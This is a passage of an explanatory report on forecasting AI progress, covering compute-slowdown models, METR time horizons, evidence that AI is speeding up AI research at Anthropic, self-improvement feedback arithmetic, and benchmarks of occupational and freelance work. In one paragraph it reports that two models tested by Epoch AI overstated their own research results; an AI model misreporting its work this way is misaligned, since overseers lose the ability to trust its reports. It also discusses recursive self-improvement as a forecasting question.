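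Each doubling took much less additional compute than that because algorithms also improved, by an estimated 3.5 times per year. If compute grows fourfold per year, effective compute grows 14-fold, and 14^0.454 gives yearly growth of 3.3 times, which matches METR's seven-month doubling time. They match by construction, because the 3.5 estimate is the growth that compute doesn't explain. The 95% interval for algorithmic progress runs from about 2 to 37 times per year, which is too wide to be very useful.

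Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. They therefore forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies.

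The delay is longer for the 80% horizon because more of its doublings fall after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, each doubling that remains when the slowdown starts adds 7 months of delay. 80% horizons have typically been a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons, so they need at least two more doublings to reach the same length.

For the same reason, the seven-year figure does not work as a forecast for today. The paper's baseline assumes that horizons double every seven months, and they have since grown much faster. If they keep doubling every 131 days, 50% horizons will reach a month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins, and 80% horizons will do so sometime in 2028. A slowdown in 2028 would then hardly delay either milestone, but it would delay the point when horizons reach a year.

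The paper's appendix checks the rule in two ways. Adding human researchers to the second equation makes little difference, because halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. The shape of F matters much more. The Llama and Qwen results level off slightly at the largest sizes, and if that reflects real diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% rises from two years to seven. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider results from two model families decisive.

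The model's biggest omission, a deliberate one, is AI's effect on research. The main version of its equation for algorithms includes no researchers, human or artificial, so AI that does research can't speed up algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI ever faster on a fixed stock of chips, and the paper presents its forecasts as conditional on that not happening. Whitfill has since written *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with eight other economists, which goes through simple models of how AI might accelerate AI research. METR introduced the paper in a July research note (METR, 2026).

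### Money, power and a cheap gain that runs out

If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, a developer who quadruples its compute annually has to spend 2.7 times as much each year. At that rate, a $10 billion budget grows to about $500 billion after four years.

Revenue has helped to pay for this so far. The revenue of the leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in spring 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, 2026). Growth has slowed since then. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after about 144% in the second (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). That rate is still 4.7-fold per year, but the company has also committed to about $895 billion of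 future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI's revenue barely grew between late September and late November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

Chips also lose value quickly. According to just a tourist, the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 is in the hundreds of billions of dollars, much more than they earn directly from AI services, and they are racing a "depreciation clock". New capabilities have to bring in money before the hardware is obsolete and the debts fall due. Power and construction are also limits, because a data center takes time to build even when the money is available. Stargate, OpenAI's building program, is sized at around $500 billion and several gigawatts. Whitfill and colleagues cite Epoch AI's forecast that lengthening lead times will slow the growth of compute.

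Another limit is on scaling up reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Early increases added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. If it takes 1% of a model's training compute, using ten times as much raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

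*METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that horizon growth will fall back below tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning becomes a sizable share of compute. Toby Ord, who makes a similar argument, thought developers could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He expected the slowdown to show mainly from 2027 onward. He also points out that reinforcement learning works for tasks where success can be checked automatically, so benchmark gains have become a poorer guide to performance on other tasks.

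This is a good argument because its arithmetic doesn't depend on any fitted curve. But it assumes that no other easy gain will come along, which is also the point in dispute over stacked S-curves.

### The same score for less money

Although each new gain costs more, it gets cheaper over time to match performance that AI has already reached. In the Epoch AI report *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, the cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, this decline is four times as fast as that for DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that for lithium batteries.

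*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites an example from the report. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 per question. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 per question, a roughly 725-fold drop in price in under 18 months.

A fall this steep can outweigh logarithmic returns. Suppose that, at any given time, a model one step more capable costs ten times as much to run. After a year, that better model costs 10/13 of what the current one costs today, so capability rises by more than one step per year on a constant budget.

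But Roodman's figures cover the cost of running models, while the cost of training the best model has been rising. A falling price for scores that models have already reached also isn't evidence that they will keep reaching higher ones. Small models often learn from the outputs of larger ones, and in those cases someone has to pay to train the larger model first.

Better algorithms also cut the cost of training and running a model of any given ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, has about 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 49 billion of them, or 3%, for each piece of text. According to just a tourist, designs like this change the constants in the curve but leave it logarithmic. That is true of a single improvement, but a steady stream of them makes effective compute grow faster than physical compute every year.

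How far algorithmic progress can replace growth in compute depends on where that progress comes from. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need compute. If that is correct, algorithmic progress would slow when compute growth slows, which is when developers would need it most. If progress comes mainly from researchers' ideas and labor, AI could take over much of the work.

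### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessment behind the November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues. Over about eleven weeks, METR reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. It relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to a summary of the assessment, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

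That estimate depends on how METR analyzes the data. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Only the scores of unreleased models are evidence against that reading.

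METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current speed-up to AI (the 80% guess mentioned earlier), but thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no shortage of compute or data holding Anthropic back. They add that METR warned the acceleration may not extend from well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, to messy ones.

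Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", as METR puts it, because it said the details could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to take the 80% judgment largely on trust, although the 1.9 is a published measurement with a wide range.

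METR has sometimes disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

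If METR is right, it's a problem for the compute-slowdown model, in which progress can't accelerate unless compute does. The model could still hold if Anthropic's experimental compute grew much faster than its training compute. More likely, the model's assumption that researchers don't matter is no longer a good approximation.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up as of October, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organizational investment. A few weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent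 gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The steady index is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but the two don't strictly contradict each other, because AI may be doing much of the work that keeps an old trend going.

AI has done less well in direct tests of independent research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

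These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic. A researcher who supplies the ideas can get much more done by handing the coding, debugging and running of experiments to an AI, even if the AI has no good ideas of its own. This is also consistent with METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

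### How much help would double the pace?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) The growth rate of effective compute is the growth rate of algorithms plus that of training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute growth is unchanged, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate, since 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this to a range of two to three times.

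The next step is from algorithms to labor. Suppose that labor and experimental compute matter equally, so that

research output = √(labor × compute)

With compute unchanged, doubling output takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies the effective labor of Anthropic's researchers by about ten, but says this is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiplier of about 12.

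Published data on coding are hard to reconcile with a figure as high as ten. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If coding was half of a researcher's work, and the two halves combine in the same way as labor and compute above, eight times as much code makes the researcher √8, or 2.8, times as productive. The models have improved since then, and they help with more than coding. Even so, Cotra inferred the figure of ten by working backward from METR's estimate, so it isn't independent evidence for that estimate.

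### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

A one-time speed-up makes exponential growth steeper. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if better AI speeds up research enough that each improvement takes less time than the last. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

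Davidson doesn't put numbers on the stages, but the equations above make it possible to try. Let research labor grow as A^m, where A is again the quality of algorithms. Let α be labor's share in research effort, with compute making up the rest. If the amount of compute is fixed, progress accelerates when

m · α · (λ/β) > 1

The three factors correspond to the three stages. For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates of 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, which multiply to 0.64. The loop sustains itself only if m is above about 1.6, which means that each doubling of A must roughly triple the available research labor. An m above 1 is plausible, because better algorithms let developers run more copies of an AI on the same chips and make each copy more capable, but no one knows whether m reaches 1.6.

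Davidson finds that the METR assessment strengthens the case for the first stage most, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large increase in useful labor. The third stage gains a little support, since some recent progress came from advances, such as reinforcement learning, that proved easier than expected.

The middle stage matters most. On a strict bottleneck view, extra researchers are useless without extra compute to test their ideas, so α would be close to zero. Davidson thinks that a doubling of progress without faster compute growth rules out this view. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later, when labor has grown much more than compute, or one that arises because the benefits of some algorithms appear only in very large training runs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examined the question using data on four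 leading labs from 2014 to 2024, but the two versions of its model gave conflicting answers.

The best-known statement of the optimistic view is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, probably faster than research effort has grown. That suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI does all the research. Forethought treats limited compute as an obstacle with plausible workarounds, such as making experiments more efficient. If those workarounds succeed completely, α rises to 1 and m only has to exceed about 1.05. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much research can advance without more chips.

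The speed-up could also fade simply because agents run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and it cites several researchers who think agents so far get only the low-hanging fruit. A robot with a fixed reach would quickly pick the low apples and then stop helping. Progress keeps its new pace only if each generation of agents can make harder improvements than the last.

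Davidson considers the loop a real possibility but "far from inevitable". Even without it, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. A seven-month doubling time would then shrink to between 2.3 and 3.5 months and stay there. Growth would still be exponential, but the horizon would grow at least tenfold every year.

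## Trends on test tasks drawn from many occupations

AI research is mostly software work, as are nearly all the tasks behind METR's chart, but most people have other kinds of jobs. AI is also improving quickly on tests drawn from other occupations, but it often does about as well on long tasks as on short ones. In those cases, a time horizon is a poor measure of its ability.

### The same measure in other fields

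METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, applies the measure to existing benchmarks in fields from contest mathematics to driving.

| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer by screen or web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
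| Driving (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | – |

A 50-fold gap in horizon is 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use was almost two years behind programming, which matches METR's estimate of the lag. Driving falls further behind each year because its horizon doubles only every 20 months.

METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the method leans toward that answer. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, s. For those, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own tasks, and worked back to the horizon. If every task in the benchmark takes a person the same time t, the calculation comes down to

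log₂ h = log₂ t + ln(s/(1 − s)) / 0.6

A score that climbs from 10% to 90% then always produces 7.3 doublings of the horizon. A score that follows an ordinary S-curve from 0% to 100% always produces a horizon that grows exponentially. METR had more detailed results for some benchmarks, including its own, so the problem affects only part of the comparison.

The method also requires longer tasks to be harder for AI. METR left out a benchmark if, for most models, doubling the length of a task raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. Video questions did not meet this requirement. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Price is also a poor guide to difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

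None of these benchmarks tests much of what managers and nurses do, and METR notes that those are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, is the broadest test of ordinary paid work. It started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks that make up each occupation. The study used GPT-4 to select the 63% of listed tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in up to 700 words.

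People with at least six months of experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. They also said how long the task would take a person. The study counts a rating of 7 or more as success, which means that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

The two patterns in the title differ in how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a crashing wave, it falls steeply, so an improvement in AI brings big gains on tasks near one length and little change elsewhere, until the next improvement reaches longer tasks. In a rising tide, success depends only weakly on length, and AI improves gradually on tasks of every length. The table shows how success rates change in each case when the 50% horizon grows from one hour to ten. The steeper curve uses the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimate from METR's data, and the shallower one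 uses the slope they found on their own tasks.

| Human time for the task | Steep curve, before | Steep curve, after | Flat curve, before | Flat curve, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 75% | 90% | 57% | 63% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 75% | 50% | 57% |
| 10 hours | 25% | 50% | 43% | 50% |
| 100 hours | 10% | 25% | 37% | 43% |

METR's average curve for single models is about twice as steep as the steep curve here, which would make the wave sharper. On the flat curve, a tenfold increase in the horizon adds only 6 or 7 percentage points to the success rate for tasks of any length.

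Mertens and colleagues found a tide. Across all models and tasks, their fitted curve is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀(human minutes)

Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length, while larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks. The average success rate ranged from 50% on legal tasks to 69% on the parts of installation, maintenance and repair work that involve text. In about half of the 22 job families, task length had no statistically detectable relationship with success.

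The first results came out in March 2026, and Mertens and colleagues replaced them in July with a much larger data set.

| | March 2026 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Ratings | over 17,000 | 60,845 |
| Success in the second quarter of 2024 | about 50% on 3–4 hour tasks | about 60% on 1.5-hour tasks |
| Success in the third quarter of 2025 | about 65% on 3–4 hour tasks | over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks |
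| Yearly gain in success | 8–11 points | 7.9–10 points |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Projection for most text tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

### Why a horizon is a poor summary of a flat curve

Between the two versions, the yearly gain in success became slightly smaller, but the doubling time of the horizon fell from 3.8 months to 2.7 months. At these rates, the horizon grows 22-fold per year instead of ninefold.

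When a success curve is nearly flat, a small upward shift greatly changes where it crosses 50%. The fitted curve gives the models as a group a horizon of 100 hours at 50% success, three hours at 60%, four minutes at 70% and three seconds at 80%. The three-second figure is far outside the data, and a manager could not plan around a measure that falls from 100 hours to three seconds when the required success rate rises by 30 points.

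The level of the horizon is just as sensitive to small changes in the data. For a typical task of 2.75 hours, the March data gave a success rate of about 50% in the second quarter of 2024, and the July data gave 56.6%. That small revision moves the 50% horizon from about three hours to between 20 and 30 hours.

Doubling times have the same problem, because for a given yearly gain in log-odds, the doubling time is proportional to the slope of the curve. If the slope were as steep as in METR's data, the gain that Mertens and colleagues measured would give a doubling time of nearly 11 months instead of 2.7. So the short doubling time isn't evidence that AI is improving faster at office work than at software. Mertens and colleagues say they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, and METR's own rule supports that choice, since doubling the length of the tasks in their study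 raises the odds of failure by only 8% or 9%, far below the 28% that METR requires.

Progress at stricter quality levels looks faster by one measure and slower by the other. The horizon doubles every 1.6 months for answers better than an average worker's, faster than for acceptable answers. But the failure rate for these better answers takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years for acceptable ones.

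### Is the tide real?

Subject matter doesn't seem to explain why this curve is so much flatter than METR's. The slope for computer and mathematical occupations is −0.29, close to the average for all jobs, while the slope for METR's data is −1.08. Excluding METR's shortest tasks changes its slope only to −0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that a typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

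The task format is a more likely explanation. Every example supplied all the information needed, in about 150 words, and the models didn't have to open files, use software or go back and forth with anyone. Mertens and colleagues argue that the 700-word cap should have hurt long tasks most and made the curve steeper. That may be so, but a 20-hour job that fits into a short prompt and a two-page answer has probably lost many of the steps at which long jobs go wrong. The flat curve is therefore good evidence about drafting and analysis on request, but much weaker evidence about carrying a job through from start to finish.

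### Complete freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 complete projects. Most came from freelancers hired on the platform Upwork, who sold samples of work they had already done. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took over 100 hours. The projects include 3D design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The collection leaves out physical work, work that needs contact with the client, and jobs that are hard to evaluate on a web page, such as back-end programming.

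Three human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025, the best system on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* was Manus, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. The paper lists amateurish quality and incomplete work as the most common faults, and places most of the early successes in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. By July 2026, the best score was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1%.) In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra,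 according to Anthropic figures reported by Hinchcliffe (2026) in *The Looming Labor Cliff*.

Some of this rise comes from better test conditions. In the original tests, agents could spend up to $30 per project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety raised the budget to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave agents up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent to criticize the first one's work. The models clearly improved too, since Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same round, although Fable 5 had three times the budget.

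The July results also bear on the question of waves and tides. The success rates of the three newest models were flat or rose slightly on projects that take humans longer, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate time horizons. Its examples make this result plausible. Current models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. These are full projects with files and software, so the format of the MIT study can't be the only reason for flat curves. A better explanation is that the projects differ in so many other ways that length hardly matters. METR's tasks are much more alike, and among similar tasks, length may well be the main reason one is harder than another.

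The choice of judge can also change the trend. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on four older models, which human evaluators had scored at 3.3% on average. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.25%. Using the AI judge's score for GPT-5.5 would have made the increase over the older models look more than fivefold instead of about twofold. The AI judge missed, for example, that an attractive picture of a bathroom came from an image generator and not from the 3D model the client had ordered.

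### Deliverables from 44 occupations

*GDPval*, from OpenAI, covers more conventional professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. They built tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience and compared the models' deliverables with those of human experts. In October 2025 they reported that the best models were approaching the experts' quality and that performance had improved "roughly linearly over time."

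The longest recent series comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version, GDPval-AA, and reports Elo ratings instead of percentages. Elo ratings, which come from chess, depend on how often one competitor beats another, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The highest rating on the *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* was 1667 in March 2026 (GPT-5.4), 1777 in April (GPT-5.5) and 1890 in June (Claude Opus 4.8). The 223-point gap between March and June implies that June's best model would win 78% of comparisons with March's. GPT-5.5's rating hardly changed between April and June, so drift in the scale doesn't explain the rise.

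The current ratings are on a new scale, so we can't compare them with the earlier ones. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and the top six entries are within 36 points, which is little more than the margin of error for a single rating. Fable 5.2 is sixth with 1830, although it did twice as well as Opus 5.5 on the RLI, so the best model for conventional office documents is evidently not always the best for freelance projects.

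Elo ratings have no ceiling, so they remain useful when percentage scores approach 100%. But because they also have no fixed zero, a steady rise shows only that new models keep beating old ones, not how much of their work a client would accept.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on the RLI and GDPval rise. But they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for even very high scores to mean that AI can take over whole digital professions.

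### Why every percentage flattens

These results could all be parts of one S-curve, though they seem to show three different curves. The best score on the RLI has been doubling about every three months, scores on GDPval rose in a straight line, and Mertens and colleagues project that gains will shrink as success nears 100%.

Suppose that AI's log-odds of success on a set of tasks rise by a constant amount δ per year. The success rate p then grows at the rate

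dp/dt = δ · p · (1 − p)

This is an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, so it starts nearly exponential. Around 50%, p · (1 − p) changes very little, so the curve looks like a straight line. Near 100%, few failures remain, and the gains shrink toward zero. The results of Mertens and colleagues imply a δ of about 0.36, which gives a gain of 9 percentage points per year at 50% success, 3 at 90% and 1 at 97%.

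The odds of success keep growing exponentially, doubling about every 1.9 years. An employer might still care a great deal about the last few percentage points, because raising the success rate from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures.

The RLI shows how much the choice of curve matters once a score is no longer near zero. If the score of 41.3% kept doubling every three months, it would pass 100% in early March 2027, which is impossible. If the log-odds instead kept rising at their average pace since October 2025, the score would be about 67% in March and reach 90% in late summer 2027. Neither projection is a reliable forecast, because the October 2025 score depends on six projects and the test conditions have changed since then.

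Mertens and colleagues describe their projection as an upper bound because growth in compute may slow. That label now looks doubtful, because the newest models in their study date from August 2025 and nearly all of the rise on the RLI came from models released after that.

### Time saved by professionals

The tests described so far had AI working alone. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, measured how much faster professionals work with help from better models, and related the speedup to the models' training compute.

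In the first experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed a total of 1,800 tasks. Each translator worked with one of 13 models or without AI. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute raised translators' speed by 12.3% and their earnings per minute by 16.1%. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as skilled ones.

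The second experiment involved more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models and a control group. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and participants could double their pay by doing good work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time per task by about 8%, and each tenfold increase in training compute cut it by 6.3%. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and the rest to better algorithms.

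The second figure is a clear case of logarithmic returns. At that rate, halving the time per task would take nearly 11 tenfold increases in compute. The trend over calendar time is less extreme because compute and algorithms both improve every year, but at 8% a year, halving the time still takes more than eight years. METR's horizons doubled in less than a tenth of that time over the same period.

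Both can be true of the same models, because a horizon measures which tasks AI can do, while Merali measured how long people take when they use it. The models' unaided work improved steadily with training compute, but the work people handed in with the models' help did not. People seem to have stopped improving their work once it was good enough. Total earnings also rose far more on analysis and writing ($1.58 per minute) than on tasks that involved several steps with other software ($0.34).

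The 8% figure is probably too low for the AI agents of late 2026. Participants had only a chatbot with few tools, and Merali warns that the results may therefore understate what the models could do on multi-step tasks. The yearly trend is barely statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04). Merali projects from these savings that further scaling could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years.

The last column of the table gives the curve that each set of results can support, and its limits.

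| Data | Type of work | Measure | Observed trend | Curve it can or can't support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, July 2025 | Software, science, mathematics, computer use, driving | 50% time horizon | Doubling every 2–6 months in most fields, 20 months in driving | Supports an exponential, though partly by assumption where only overall scores exist |
| Mertens and colleagues | Text tasks from most US occupations | Share of answers accepted without edits | Up 8–10 points per year at all lengths | Supports a steady rise in log-odds; can't support an exponential in task length |
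| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | Share done at least as well as a professional | 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year | Fits an exponential or the early part of an S-curve; the exponential can't last past 100% |
| GDPval | Deliverables from 44 occupations | Quality compared with experts | Roughly linear up to October 2025 | Supports a straight line over a short period; can't show what comes next |
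| GDPval-AA | Same kind of work | Elo rating | Up 223 points from March to June 2026 | Supports continued progress; too short to establish a shape |
| Merali, 2024 | Translation with AI help | Speed of work | Up 12.3% per tenfold compute | Supports logarithmic returns; gives no trend over time |
| Merali, 2025 | Consulting, data analysis and management with AI help | Time per task | Down 8% per year, or 6.3% per tenfold compute | Supports logarithmic returns and slow yearly gains; can't separate a slow exponential from a straight line |

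## Why real work shows smaller gains than benchmarks

OpenAI's researchers hand much of their daily work to AI agents, and the company estimates that in October 2026 the agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks in METR's updated suite that take a person about a working week. Both results are from fall 2026 and mostly cover software and AI research. A forecast for ordinary jobs depends on why the results differ so much and whether the difference is growing.

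### What agents finish inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses an AI classifier to decide whether the agent did what the researcher asked, and leaves out tasks with an unclear outcome. It groups the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person. Both the lengths and the outcomes are therefore less certain than METR's, which come mostly from timing people on the tasks and scoring the results automatically.

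A sequel from November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, uses an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is a strict standard, because an agent that needs one short correction doesn't pass. In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the preceding six months involved at least one intervention, so counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate for those tasks by more than half. But a researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task still saves most of that time. This may be why OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly despite the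 failures. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

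OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise in success rates since March may not be due only to better agents. Success rates differ so much between kinds of work that shifting a fifth of all tasks from inference code to monitoring would raise the overall rate by 11 percentage points, even if the agents didn't improve. That is nearly half of the 23-point rise on two-to-four-hour tasks. Monitoring was among the uses that grew most between January and August.

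Changes in what researchers delegate could also hide progress. The September report says they were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. If the tasks within each length band also became harder, a constant success rate would mean that the agents had improved. The published figures can't show which effect was larger.

### What benchmarks leave out

Benchmark designers usually need tasks that a program can score. Naam, whose critique of METR's chart is covered in the first section, argues that this requirement favors clear-cut tasks over the messy tasks of real jobs, even within software.

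Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks in METR's original suite for messiness, using 16 properties such as whether a mistake can be undone, whether the environment changes during the task, and whether the worker must seek out information. AI did worse on messier tasks, even after accounting for task length, but it improved about as fast on them as on less messy ones. This is some of the best evidence that messiness delays progress without reducing its rate. The evidence covers only a narrow range, since no task scored above 8 out of 16. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

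Automatic scoring also misses faults that a colleague would notice. When maintainers of software projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, they rejected half of them for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions, as *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports. (A human programmer would normally get comments and a second try, so a rejected first version isn't quite a failed task.)

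A stricter standard of this kind can eliminate a horizon as well as shorten it. Suppose reviewers reject half of the passing work at every task length. Even an agent that passes every automatic test would then produce acceptable work only 50% of the time. No task would be short enough for the agent to be 80% reliable, so it would have no 80% horizon, even if its horizon on the automatic tests were a week.

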